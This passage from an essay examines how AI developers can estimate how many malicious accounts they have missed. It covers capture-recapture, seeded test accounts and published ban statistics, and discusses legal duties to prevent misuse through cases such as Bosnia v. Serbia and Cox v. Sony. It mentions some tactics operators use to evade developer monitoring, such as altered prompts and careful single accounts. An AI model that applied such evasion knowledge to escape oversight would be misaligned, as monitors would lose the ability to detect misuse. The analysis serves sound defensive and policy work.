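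All these calculations assume 100 guilty accounts, a number that a real company would not know. It could try to estimate the number by reviewing random accounts, but if one account in 100,000 is guilty, it would need to review about 300,000 to have a 95 percent chance of finding even one. Sampling just below the threshold is more efficient. The lower threshold flags about 9,030 accounts that the original one doesn't, and 30 of them are guilty. If the company reviewed a random tenth of these accounts, it would expect to find about three guilty ones and could infer that the whole group contained about 30. This estimate would still leave out the ten guilty accounts that the detector misses at both thresholds.

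### Capture-recapture

Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and later count how many fish in a second catch are marked. This method is called capture-recapture, and its simplest version is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, named after the ornithologist Frederick Lincoln and the fisheries biologist C. G. Johannes Petersen.

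A developer can estimate the total number of misusing accounts by comparing two lists. For example, its own systems might find 60 misusing accounts, while outside leads from other companies, journalists and victims point to 40, with 24 accounts on both lists. If the outside leads are independent of what the systems detect, those 40 accounts are a fair test of the systems, which found 24 of them, or 60 percent. If the systems also found 60 percent of all misusing accounts, the total would be about 100.

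To get the general formula, let *N* be the unknown total, *n*1 and *n*2 the lengths of the two lists, and *m* the number of accounts on both. The company's systems should have found about the same share of the outside list as of the whole population, so

*m* / *n*2 = *n*1 / *N*, and therefore *N* = *n*1 × *n*2 / *m*.

Here that is 60 × 40 / 24 = 100. The company has found 60 + 40 − 24 = 76 different accounts, so an estimated 24 are missing. (It is a coincidence that this equals the overlap.)

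| | In the outside leads | Not in the outside leads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found internally | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Not found internally | 16 | 24 (estimated) | 40 (estimated) |
| Total | 40 | 60 (estimated) | 100 (estimated) |

The estimate is rough even when everything goes well. With 100 guilty accounts and lists of these lengths, chance alone could easily make the overlap as small as 19 or as large as 29. The company would estimate that about 45 accounts were undetected if the overlap were 19, but only about 12 if it were 29.

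### When the estimate goes wrong

The formula depends on several assumptions:

- The population stays the same while the company compiles both lists.
- Every account on the lists is guilty.
- Staff can tell when an outside lead and an internal finding concern the same account.
- Being on one list makes an account neither more nor less likely to be on the other.

The population of accounts changes constantly because banned actors open new ones. The company can reduce this problem by using a short period, such as a month, but it will then have fewer accounts to compare.

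Innocent accounts on the internal list usually make the estimate too high, because outsiders are unlikely to report the same ones. If the company used its 1,060 raw flags instead of the 60 accounts that reviewers confirmed, it would calculate 1,060 × 40 / 24, or about 1,770 guilty accounts.

Matching the lists is difficult because outsiders rarely know the name of an account. They see a phishing email or a fake social media profile. In a case OpenAI described in October 2025, somebody had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages, which made the match easy. Without such an identifier, the company will miss some matches, which makes *m* smaller and *N* larger.

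The lists are also unlikely to be independent. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a group in Cambodia that the company began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. If staff record accounts found this way as internal discoveries, the estimate will be too low. Suppose the company in the example follows up the leads on all 16 accounts that its systems had missed and adds those accounts to its own list. The internal list now has 76 accounts and includes all 40 from the outside list, so the formula gives 76 × 40 / 40 = 76, and the company concludes that it has missed nobody. To avoid this, it has to record how it first learned of each account and freeze the internal list before anyone reads the tips.

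Even with perfect records, the estimate will be too low if the accounts that are hardest for the company to find are also the hardest for outsiders to find. Suppose 50 of the 100 guilty accounts belong to careless operators and 50 to careful ones. The company finds 90 percent of the careless accounts and 30 percent of the careful ones, while outsiders find 70 percent and 10 percent. The company still finds 60 accounts (45 + 15) and outsiders still find 40 (35 + 5), but the overlap is larger. If the two searches are independent within each group, about 33 accounts will be on both lists (31.5 careless and 1.5 careful). The formula then gives a total of 60 × 40 / 33, or about 73 accounts. The two lists together contain 67, so the company would estimate that about six accounts remain undetected. The actual number is 33, and nearly all of them belong to careful operators.

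This is the most serious problem for anyone worried about spies, since a competent intelligence service tries to avoid everyone's attention. A third list lets statisticians check whether some of the lists depend on each other and partly correct for it. But adding more lists won't reveal an account that has no chance of appearing on any of them.

The estimate can also be too high. A tool like Clio is good at finding repetition across many accounts, while a journalist may hear about a propagandist who uses only one. If the two methods mostly find different kinds of operation, few accounts will appear on both lists, which inflates the estimate. A company therefore shouldn't treat the result as a minimum unless it has checked which kinds of account are on each list.

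The developer also has to decide whether to count accounts or clusters of accounts. When investigators find one account in a cluster, they usually find others soon afterwards, so 60 accounts may represent only five discoveries. Counting clusters makes more sense, but the numbers are then so small that one more match could change the estimate a great deal.

### Seeded test accounts

A company can also estimate its detection rate by opening test accounts that imitate a hostile operation, without telling its investigators which ones they are. If it opens 50 and its systems catch 30, that suggests a detection rate of 60 percent. If the same systems have caught 60 real misusing accounts, the total number of such accounts is about 60 / 0.6 = 100. But with only 50 test accounts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 46 to 74 percent, which means a total between roughly 80 and 130.

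Using test accounts is a form of capture-recapture in which the company makes the second list itself. The company doesn't need outside leads, and it knows for certain which test accounts should count as misusing. If it keeps the test secret, no tip can contaminate the result.

The drawback is that testers have to know what to imitate, and they know most about the operations the company has already caught. If all 50 test accounts behave like the careless operators above, the company will catch about 45 and conclude that its detection rate is 90 percent. It would then estimate a total of about 67 guilty accounts, when there are 100. Independent testers who invent new methods would give a more realistic figure, but they can still only guess what an intelligence service does. They also can't break into a real ministry to make the test convincing, and they may not have stolen keys, payment cards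 in other people's names, or accounts with a history of months of ordinary use.

Test accounts can also help measure false positives if some of them imitate innocent users whose work looks suspicious, such as security testers. But confirming a rate as low as 0.01 percent takes a very large test. If the detector flagged none of 10,000 innocent accounts, the company could only be reasonably confident that the false positive rate was below about 0.03 percent, which in the example would still allow 3,000 innocent people to be flagged.

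### What developers publish

Outsiders don't have the numbers that these methods require, but Anthropic does publish how many accounts it bans. It reported 1.1 million for the second half of 2024 in *Platform Security* (2025) and 690,000 for the first half of 2025 in *System Trust and Reporting* (2025). The January 2026 edition of that page gives 1.45 million for the second half of 2025, and the July 2026 edition gives 11.4 million for the first half of 2026.

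Espionage presumably changed less than Anthropic's ban totals, which fell by more than a third and then grew sixteenfold within a year. Anthropic may have gained users, automated more of its bans or faced more resellers. It may also have changed what it counted. In 2025 it described its bans as enforcement of its usage policy, but in 2026 it also mentioned its terms of service and its rules about which countries it serves. The latest total may therefore include people banned only for logging in from a country Anthropic doesn't serve. Anthropic doesn't break down the total by reason, and it rounds to the nearest 100,000, so the 100 guilty accounts in the invented example would be too few to show. The 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied can't provide that breakdown, because Anthropic chose them for the detail in their records.

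Appeals give a little information about how many bans were mistaken. In the first half of 2026, banned users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, so about 11 percent of appeals succeeded, compared with about 4 percent in the second half of 2024. If every successful appeal corrected a mistake, at least about 0.4 percent of the bans were wrong. If users who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, the figure would be about 11 percent, or 1.2 million accounts. The true share is probably lower, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, though some innocent users may have opened another account instead of appealing. These figures aren't enough to calculate the false positive rate, which also depends on how many innocent accounts Anthropic has.

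Anthropic publishes more detail about child abuse material. It separates the 12,614 reports that came from matching files against known images from the 2,018 that came from a classifier for new material. These two sets wouldn't work as lists for capture-recapture. The classifier is meant to find what matching can't, so a small overlap wouldn't indicate how much both had missed. But the figures show that a company can publish its results by detection method. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) distinguishes the company's own proactive detection from reports by users. These two channels might provide usable lists if Anthropic also published the overlap, although the victim of a phishing email rarely knows which chatbot wrote it, and so which company to report it to.

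Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing contains a broader estimate. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, the company estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were violating its terms, probably including rival laboratories training their own models on Claude's answers. Vedomosti calculates that this came to between $1.66 billion and $2.33 billion in nine months, and describes the customers as ones Anthropic later identified as violators. If so, the estimate counts what customers paid before Anthropic caught them and excludes those it never caught. A share of revenue is also a poor guide to the number of accounts, since one large reseller may spend more than thousands of ordinary users.

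OpenAI has estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to carry them out. That ratio doesn't measure the number of scammers, and it is probably too high if OpenAI counted only the scams it had detected, because scammers, unlike people checking for scams, try to hide what they are doing.

Developers mention leads from partners in individual cases, but those anecdotes don't provide a second list. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published cases wouldn't work as the two lists either. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. It also said that the actor behind one of them, which it called "A2Z", was behind an operation that Anthropic had exposed. But OpenAI made that connection by reading Anthropic's report, both companies choose which cases to publish, and many actors may use only one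 of the two services. A small overlap could mean that the companies have different customers, even if each has caught nearly all the actors misusing its service.

### A number without names

A careful estimate can be good evidence inside a company, where staff can see both lists and run their own tests. If capture-recapture and seeded accounts both suggest that about 24 hostile accounts remain, the company has a rough estimate, which is much more informative than knowing that a service of its size must have some. The company can use it to judge whether its monitoring is improving, and it partly determines how hard the company should look for the rest.

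But the estimate is still statistical knowledge, K(∃x Mx) with an estimated count, and doesn't identify anybody. After the company bans the 76 guilty accounts it has found, it has less reason to suspect any particular remaining customer. When all 100 guilty accounts were active, an account chosen at random had a 1 in 100,000 chance of being guilty. After the bans, the chance falls to about 1 in 417,000.

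## What the developer owes regarding undetected accounts

Suppose the company has banned its 76 accounts and estimates that about 24 others remain. It can't close accounts it can't find, and by the timing argument it isn't knowingly contributing to what they do. Some of the 24 may belong to actors the company has banned before. Others may belong to strangers whose methods its investigators have just learned to recognize. The rest may look like ordinary customers to everyone at the company. The company can do different things in each case, so its obligations probably differ too.

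The developer's duties regarding undetected accounts are duties to prevent harm, and a company can neglect them without being an accomplice. A court case about genocide shows how failing to prevent harm differs from being complicit in it.

### Complicity and failure to prevent

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces captured the town of Srebrenica and killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men. Serbia, then part of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, had long supported those forces with money and military aid. In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the International Court of Justice (ICJ 2007), which hears disputes between states, had to decide what Serbia was responsible for.

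The judges had little doubt that the killers relied at least partly on resources they had received under Serbia's general policy of support. They still rejected the charge of complicity in genocide. An accomplice, they held, must at least be aware that the perpetrators intend to destroy the group. The Bosnian Serb commanders decided to kill the men only shortly before doing so, and Bosnia had not proved that the authorities in Belgrade knew of the decision. The judges also counted only the aid that a state supplies after it becomes aware, which is the timing argument applied to an army. (In its summary of the case, the ICJ wrote that the accomplice "was aware or should have been aware" of the intent, but the judgment itself requires actual awareness.)

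Serbia had a separate duty to prevent genocide, which begins when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. On July 14 the European Union's negotiator, Carl Bildt, had pressed Serbia's president, Slobodan Milošević, to get aid organizations access to the people of Srebrenica. The judges concluded that Serbia could hardly have been unaware of the danger. They found that it had violated this duty, because no other state had comparable influence over the Bosnian Serbs and Serbia could not show that it had done anything to prevent the genocide.

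A state must use the means reasonably available to it to prevent genocide, but it doesn't have to succeed. Those means depend on its influence over the likely perpetrators and on what the law allows it to do. It can't excuse inaction by proving that its efforts would have failed, partly because several states acting together might have succeeded. But Serbia owed no compensation for failing in this duty, because the judges couldn't tell whether its efforts would have averted the genocide. A Dutch appeal court later relied on the same threshold of serious risk in a case about Gaza. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, quotes the court's reasoning that the duty would be of little practical use if states could wait for a final judgment before acting.

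*Bosnia v. Serbia* supports the idea that a supplier can be cleared of complicity and still be at fault. Serbia supplied help under a general policy, without proven knowledge of the crime the help would serve, which is roughly how a developer serves an account it hasn't detected. Lepora and Goodin, by contrast, accept culpable ignorance in place of knowledge, so by their standard a developer that should have found an account may be complicit in what its user does. Either way, one has to ask what the developer should have found out and how much effort that would have taken.

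The analogy is poor in other respects. The judges were interpreting a treaty on genocide, and they declined to say whether states have any general duty to prevent other people's wrongs. Companies haven't signed the treaty, and most misuse of chatbots is far less grave. A developer's duty rests mainly on the fact that its own product helps carry out the misuse and hardly anyone else can see the logs. Serbia also knew who the likely killers were but was unsure what they would do, while a developer usually knows that some customers are stealing passwords but not which ones. And Serbia could have put pressure on its allies without harming innocent people, whereas a developer has to search innocent people's accounts to find the guilty ones.

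### Actors who come back

The analogy works best when the developer already knows the actor. In October 2024 OpenAI described an operation it calls "Stop News". A year later, in OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), the company announced that it had banned another set of accounts working for the same operation, which originated in Russia and looked like the work of a marketing company. (The users also wrote advertisements for unlicensed online gambling.)

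The operators had changed their methods. In 2024 they had generated an unusual number of images, but the returning accounts mostly produced text, including French scripts for short videos that praised Russia's role in Africa and prompts apparently intended for another company's video model. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, noticed that the operation's use of AI images fell sharply after Meta and OpenAI published their reports. But the operators were still supplying websites that posed as the same African and British news outlets.

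A filter tuned to heavy image production would probably have missed these accounts, while a search for the websites' names might well have found them. Operators can change their habits overnight, but they need time to build a new brand, even a small one like this, whose main X account has 172 followers. Investigators should therefore save the traces that are hard for an actor to change, and perhaps leave the most useful ones out of the published report.

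A takedown brings the developer much closer to individualized knowledge of a returning account. The developer knows that a particular actor does harm and has good reason to expect that actor to return, but it still has to find the account. OpenAI reports that scam centers very often respond to disruption by trying to start again with some of their behavior changed.

Suppose a company with ten million accounts thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a banned actor has returned with one new account. An account chosen at random then has only a 1 in 12.5 million chance of being the actor's. Now suppose the actor's new account would show two traces of the old operation: a link to one of its websites and the same odd sequence of instructions. If only one innocent account in 50 million would show both, the company should expect 0.8 guilty matches and 0.2 innocent ones, so an account that matches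 is about 80 percent likely to be the actor's. The match is also individualized evidence in Thomson's sense, because the actor's return would explain it.

A developer owes more regarding an undetected account when it has already banned the person behind it. It should record the identifying details and habits of every actor it bans, compare new accounts with them, and repeat the comparison for at least a year or two, since some actors wait before returning. If Van Rootselaar's second account shared an email address with her first, OpenAI failed in this duty by not connecting them.

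When a company watches for banned users who return, one mistaken ban can lead to another. The innocent user opens a new account, the system matches it to the banned one, and he loses that account too. A company that reinstates someone on appeal should therefore delete his identifying data from the watch list.

### Accounts that match a known pattern

The developer also learns from a takedown how an operation works, and actors it has not detected may use the same methods. By September 2026, Anthropic was finding the GTG-1002 attackers' method of automating break-ins among every class of actor it investigated. Anyone can now get much of that method by downloading a publicly available framework such as PentAGI.

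Learning such a pattern at first refines only the developer's statistical knowledge. The developer can now say that some accounts are probably running attacks *in this way*, but it has no individualized knowledge of anybody new. It can, however, search for the pattern and get a list of actual accounts. Finding them takes much less effort after the takedown than before, so failing to find them is harder to excuse.

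Suppose investigators search the past 90 days of records for a distinctive set of instructions and find 300 matching accounts, 12 of them involved in misuse. At ten minutes an account, reviewers would need 50 hours to check all 300 and find the 12. If they picked accounts at random instead, they would need about 50,000 hours for a good chance of finding even one.

The developer should search its past records as well as watch for the pattern in new conversations. Some of the operators will have finished and left, but their victims may still be using the stolen passwords. Evan Solomon requested this kind of search when he asked OpenAI to reconsider a year of flagged messages, though his request was prompted by a new rule about referrals rather than a new pattern. It would be reasonable to expect such a search after every serious takedown. The developer can't search records it has deleted or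 never kept.

Adding new patterns to the automated filters is also worthwhile, but patterns go out of date. Scammers in Cambodia, for example, told ChatGPT to leave out long dashes, which many readers had come to regard as a sign of AI writing. A more general pattern lasts longer but matches more innocent people. A sensible precaution is to test each new pattern on accounts known to be innocent before using it, and to treat a match as a reason to review the account, not to ban it.

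A developer can't always tell whether an account belongs to a returning actor or to someone who merely resembles one. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used their own tools and methods, but Anthropic judged from their approaches and objectives that they were part of one operation. OpenAI was more cautious about the overlap between the tariff cartoons and an older Chinese operation. The developer should investigate in either case, but if a resemblance is the only link, it needs more evidence from the account itself before closing the account.

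### Passing patterns to other companies

A company may be able to find some accounts only with information from another company's takedown. OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that malicious activity is seldom limited to one platform and that operators may use different AI models at different stages of their work. Each developer then sees only a few innocent-looking requests. If the company that made the takedown shares an email address the operators used, another developer can look it up in seconds and may find an account that its own filters would never have flagged.

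Public reports by security companies can help in the same way. The Korean-language cluster of accounts that OpenAI banned in 2025 overlapped with activity that the security firm Trellix had tied to phishing attacks on diplomatic missions in South Korea. OpenAI could not attribute the accounts to North Korea on that basis, but the overlap made their ordinary-looking programming requests much more worrying. OpenAI and Meta have also exchanged information about scammers, which contributed to further investigations.

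Developers should have a duty to share technical indicators promptly, at least when the danger is serious and the information doesn't expose innocent users. The ICJ's point about several states acting together applies here. A developer can't excuse its silence by saying that the actor would have moved to another model, because a warning might have helped that model's developer detect him. The company that receives a tip also takes on a duty. If the tip includes an email address that could identify the account and the company leaves it unread for a month, it can no longer say that it had no way of finding the account.

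### Accounts of which there is no sign

In August 2026 OpenAI called the campaign around the Burke Institute new and, to the best of its knowledge, previously unreported. Two months later it banned the accounts behind two more operations, which OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* names "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines". Dark Clark was Russian and ran another sham research institute, staffed by Latin Americans who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Having just investigated the Burke Institute, OpenAI had good reason to search for other invented institutes.

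Bogus Bylines would have been harder to anticipate. Its Iranian operators used ChatGPT to refine articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and to write pitches to editors, as any freelance journalist might. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that about a dozen real outlets published or syndicated nearly 100 of the articles under seven invented names between July 2025 and October 2026. If the operators used ChatGPT from the start, OpenAI served them for over a year. During that time, its staff could have been confident that some of their users were Iranian propagandists and still have had no reason to look at these accounts.

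Earlier takedowns don't bring the developer any closer to individualized knowledge of an undetected account. The developer is much like Simons's builder, who can't say which worker will be hurt but owes all of them guardrails, training and a decent safety officer, and must track accidents.

*Bosnia v. Serbia* gives little guidance here, because Serbia knew who the likely perpetrators were. The ICJ's 2025 opinion on climate change is more relevant. According to Völkerrechtsblog, the court accepted that a risk can come from the cumulative effect of acts by many states and private actors. It also agreed that a state facing a threat of serious or irreversible harm fails in its due diligence if it disregards plausible indications of the risk. A government doesn't have to know which factory will do the damage before it regulates factories. The opinion is about governments, but it shows that a duty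 of care can apply to a danger known only in the aggregate.

The developer's equivalent of the builder's precautions begins with having competent staff do ordinary monitoring and measuring how much they miss, by comparing lists or opening secret test accounts. European rules describe these duties only in part. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) observe in *Regulating AI Agents* that the EU's AI Act gives relatively little attention to the malicious misuse of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The code of practice for general-purpose models calls for extensive measures against misuse, but it is voluntary.

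The developer can also design its models to be less useful to people it hasn't caught. A model that refuses to write 50 tweets in the voices of 50 imaginary citizens obstructs every operation that asks for them, including those the company hasn't noticed. Anthropic says that its safeguards greatly reduce the ability of its powerful Mythos model to perform harmful cyber tasks, and it found no malicious cyber activity on that model in the period its September report covers. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because Anthropic would also have found nothing if an attacker had escaped detection.

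Safer design doesn't help much when the requests are innocent in themselves. No developer could refuse to edit articles about Iran. A developer could restrict its most dangerous capabilities to users who verify their identity, but the Iranian operators didn't need them.

### Arguments for a stricter and a looser duty

One could argue that a company that found 76 accounts and missed 24 is at fault for not knowing about the 24, because it evidently knows how to investigate and would surely have caught some of those it missed with twice the staff.

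The company could have found more accounts by lowering its detector's threshold, but it would also have banned many more innocent people, so showing that it could have found an account doesn't show that it should have. Success with one kind of account also doesn't prove much about another. An investigator who catches 40 accounts sharing a payment card hasn't shown that she could catch a careful officer who uses one account and somebody else's card. The company missed the 24 partly because they are harder to find.

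Hindsight also makes the argument look stronger than it is. Seven fake journalists seem conspicuous once someone has listed their names and articles side by side. Beforehand, an investigator would have had to pick the operators out from everyone writing about Iran.

But each success shows that a method works. If investigators used it on last month's conversations in one language, they need a good reason not to try it on other months and languages. The argument is therefore quite strong against a company that didn't follow up a known pattern, but weak against one that had no sign of the account it missed.

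One could argue instead that the developer owes nothing regarding people it can't identify, because it has nobody to ban, question or report. The California Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Thompson* about victims whom nobody could identify in advance.

A developer owes its effort to the people whom misuse harms, and it can protect them without knowing who threatens them. The argument that it has no duty regarding users it hasn't identified confuses these people with the person who has to be stopped. That argument would also let a developer escape nearly all its duties by never identifying anybody, even if it stayed ignorant on purpose.

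Still, the argument is right about blame for particular harms. If the company made a reasonable effort to detect misuse and had no sign that an account was involved, it isn't to blame for what the user did, even though it expected some account to do something similar. It also must not make up for its ignorance by punishing everyone who resembles a suspect, such as by banning all users who write in Russian.

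### Cost, privacy and false accusation

A developer that has done the obvious searches can always do another. To decide whether it should, the developer can compare how much different measures harm innocent people for each guilty account they find. I will use the invented figures from above and again assume that reviewers wrongly confirm one innocent account in a hundred.

| Measure | Guilty accounts found | Innocent accounts read per guilty account | Innocent accounts banned per guilty account |
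|---|---|---|---|
| Search past records for a known pattern | 12 | 24 | About 0.25 |
| Lower the detector's threshold | 30 more | 300 | 3 |

The company should search for the known pattern first, and that conclusion doesn't require deciding how much privacy is worth. Lowering the threshold might still be justified if it would find accounts that were attacking hospitals, but it would be hard to justify if the accounts were posting cartoons that nobody reads.

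The duty should also depend on the developer's means, as Serbia's depended on its influence. A company with billions in revenue can afford investigators who speak a dozen languages, and a start-up with ten employees can't. But the start-up should still have to monitor a model that can break into networks. If it can't afford to, it can offer the model to fewer people.

Much of the privacy risk comes from storing conversations, even if nobody searches them. To look back over a year, the company has to keep everybody's conversations for that long, and thieves, litigants and governments may want them too. A dissident who has discussed his plans with a chatbot may have more to fear from that archive than from an undetected propagandist. The company can keep the traces of banned operations for years and ordinary conversations for only a few months. It will then miss some old accounts, which seems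 an acceptable loss. Software can first compare accounts with the stored traces, so that staff read only the accounts that match.

Most people who are falsely accused, such as security testers, Russian translators and customers who share a VPN with a spy, resemble past culprits. A weak match can justify asking someone for verification or refusing a dangerous request, but not giving their name to another company or to the police.

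### Evidence of reasonable effort

Outsiders could learn much more about a developer's effort from dated records of what its staff did after each discovery than from the number of accounts it bans.

| Accounts | Evidence of reasonable effort | Evidence of neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Returning actors | How many banned actors came back, and how long each new account stayed open | New accounts that stayed open for months with the old email address or payment card |
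| Known patterns | Dates of the takedown, of the search of past records and of the warning to other companies | Takedowns that led to no search, and tips that nobody read |
| No sign | Results of secret tests by outsiders, including the failures, and the changes that followed | The same failure in one test after another |

The dates matter because an auditor should judge each decision by what the staff knew when they made it. The records should also count the innocent people whose conversations reviewers read and whose accounts they closed. Otherwise, a company could look diligent simply by being intrusive. Publishing the records in full would help attackers, so an independent auditor could examine the details and publish the totals and delays.

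When staff decide against a search because it would take too long or intrude on too many people's privacy, they should record the reason at the time, since an explanation written after a disaster is much less credible. They should also record searches that find nothing. Without those records, a company that searched carefully but missed an account can't show that it searched at all.

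## How the law treats a provider's knowledge of its users' wrongdoing

Dated records of what a company's staff knew can also become evidence against the company in court. How damaging they are depends on the law under which the case is brought. Some rules make a provider liable once it knows which customer is doing wrong, others require more than that knowledge, and American sanctions law can penalize a company that knew nothing about the wrongdoing.

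### Some listing and this listing

In 2004 the jeweler Tiffany bought a sample of the silver jewelry that eBay sellers offered under its name and judged about 73 percent of it fake. The trial judge thought the sampling flawed but accepted that a significant portion of the jewelry was counterfeit. eBay knew that counterfeits were being sold on its site, and Tiffany argued that this knowledge made eBay liable for the sellers' trademark infringement.

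In *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010), the federal appeals court in New York applied a test from *Inwood v. Ives*, a 1982 Supreme Court case about generic drugs. Under that test, a supplier is liable for infringement if it induces others to infringe, or if it keeps supplying someone it knows or has reason to know is infringing. The court held that, for a service like eBay, this means knowing which particular listings are fake. eBay took listings down when Tiffany reported them, so Tiffany couldn't show that eBay had knowingly left counterfeits up.

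The judges were drawing Simons's distinction in a case where the statistical evidence was unusually strong. If Tiffany's figure was right, a listing picked at random was probably fake. But eBay could not use that figure to tell a fake from a genuine bracelet that somebody was reselling. The proportion of red cabs in Thomson's example has the same limitation.

The same court reached a similar result for copyright in *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012). The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 gives hosts a "safe harbor" from damages for what their users upload. A host loses this protection if it knows of infringing material, or is aware of facts that make the infringement apparent, and doesn't promptly remove the material. YouTube employees had estimated that 75 to 80 percent of the site's streams contained copyrighted material, and Viacom argued that infringement on that scale was too obvious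 for any company to miss.

The judges held that actual knowledge and red-flag awareness must both concern specific infringements. A host has actual knowledge if it believes that a particular clip infringes, and red-flag awareness if it knows facts that would make that clip's infringement obvious to a reasonable person. But they sent the case back to the trial judge, partly because some internal emails seemed to discuss particular clips. In one exchange, a founder wanted to reject a batch of beer commercials and another asked to leave them up for a week or two longer. The trial judge ruled for YouTube again in 2013, and the parties settled the following year.

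### The test for willful blindness

Under both decisions, a provider cannot protect itself by deliberately avoiding knowledge of its users' wrongdoing. The U.S. Supreme Court set out the test for this kind of avoidance in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case about deep fryers. A Hong Kong company bought a fryer made by the French firm SEB and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It had chosen a fryer sold abroad, which therefore had no U.S. patent markings. The company then hired an attorney to check for patent problems without telling him what it had copied, and he found none.

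Inducing patent infringement requires knowledge that the induced acts infringe a patent. The Court held that willful blindness can take the place of that knowledge if the defendant

1. subjectively believes that there is a high probability that a fact exists, and
2. takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

Willful blindness requires more than recklessness or negligence. A reckless person knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, and a negligent person should have known of it but didn't.

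If a new account shows a banned actor's traces and is 80 percent likely to be his, a manager who orders the staff not to open the log probably meets both parts of the test for willful blindness. The 300 accounts that matched a known set of instructions are a harder case, because only 12 of them were guilty, and a 4 percent chance that any given account is guilty is not a high probability.

Willful blindness is even harder to prove against a company that barely looks for misuse, because the company doesn't believe that any particular account is probably hostile. It knows that some account almost certainly is, so it hasn't avoided learning that. It has arguably avoided learning which accounts are hostile, but the judges in *Viacom* allowed willful blindness to prove only knowledge of specific infringements. The doctrine therefore applies much more easily to a company that refuses to investigate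 a suspicious account than to one that does little to find such accounts, though a negligence claim might apply to both.

### ISIS on social media

In 2017 Abdulkadir Masharipov killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul on behalf of ISIS. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under an American statute that lets victims sue anyone who aids and abets an act of international terrorism by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family alleged that the companies had for years knowingly let ISIS recruit, raise money and spread propaganda on their platforms, and that their algorithms had recommended its posts.

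In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Twitter, Facebook and Google, which had been sued by the family of a man killed in an ISIS attack. The Court held that to aid and abet a wrong, a defendant must consciously and culpably participate in it so as to help it succeed. The family hadn't alleged that anyone used the platforms to plan the attack, or that the companies treated ISIS differently from other users. The companies' algorithms matched any content with anyone likely to view it. The family's complaint was mostly that the companies had failed to act.

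The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, in *The Twitter decision is about more than the internet*, summarizes the holding as a rule that generalized knowledge of terrorists among a platform's users is not enough for liability. That is right, but the family had alleged more. According to the district court's decision in *Taamneh et al v. Twitter, Inc. et al*, they claimed that the companies left some ISIS-affiliated accounts active after receiving complaints about them and made no sustained effort to stop suspended users from returning under new identifiers. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that the plaintiffs had identified no duty requiring a company to cut off customers once it discovered they were using its service for illicit ends. So a company could know of a particular ISIS account, leave it open, and still not be liable for an attack that nobody had connected with that account.

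The justices accepted that an independent duty to act might exist in some situations. They also said that someone who provides a routine service in an unusual way, or sells unusually dangerous goods, might be liable. Their example was a drug company in a 1943 case that had mailed a doctor far more morphine than any honest practice could use. A comment in the University of Chicago Legal Forum, *How Civil Aiding and Abetting Liability for Terrorist Activities Applies*, notes that Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, in a separate opinion, called the decision "narrow in important respects".

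### Cox v. Sony

Cox Communications sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Sony and other music companies had a firm called MarkMonitor trace illegal song-sharing to IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. In about two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices. Each identified a connection that Cox could match to a subscriber's account, so Cox knew that some of its customers were pirating music and could also identify their accounts.

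Cox said that it warned a subscriber after the second notice, later cut off access until the subscriber responded, and could end the service after 13 notices. It said this stopped 98 percent of the infringement that the notices identified. Sony pointed out that Cox had terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement while terminating hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. It also pointed to staff who had been unwilling to act on the notices because they wanted to keep the revenue. A jury sided with Sony and awarded $1 billion for 10,017 works, or almost $100,000 for each.

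All nine justices rejected that verdict in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), decided on March 25. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it *intended* them to use the service for that purpose. A copyright owner can prove this intent in two ways:

- The provider induced the infringement. Grokster and another file-sharing company, for instance, had promoted their software as a tool for infringing.
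- The provider tailored the service to infringement, meaning that the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

Sony had escaped liability for its Betamax video recorder in 1984 because people could lawfully use it to record a program and watch it later. Internet access has far more lawful uses than the Betamax did, and Cox had discouraged infringement with warnings and suspensions.

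Justice Thomas wrote that a company isn't liable for providing a service to the public "with knowledge that it will be used by some to infringe copyrights". A company can know this without knowing which users infringe. But Sony complained that Cox kept serving particular accounts after repeated notices about them, and Thomas held that failing to cut them off didn't make Cox liable either. Under copyright law, therefore, a provider doesn't become liable just by learning which users infringe and continuing to serve them. Willful blindness doesn't make it liable either, because it only substitutes for knowledge, and knowledge is no longer enough.

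Sony objected that this made the DMCA's safe harbor pointless. The act protects internet providers that terminate repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances, and Sony argued that Congress would have had no reason to protect them from a liability they didn't face. Thomas replied that the act creates only defenses and expressly provides that failing to qualify for one doesn't count against a provider. That is a fair reading of the text, but it leaves the safe harbor with little practical use for a company like Cox, as Cox's own lawyer conceded at the hearing.

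### Sotomayor's separate reasoning

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought Thomas had narrowed the law without justification. She wrote that his rule would let a provider sell a connection, without risking liability, to a customer who says another company has just cut him off for piracy.

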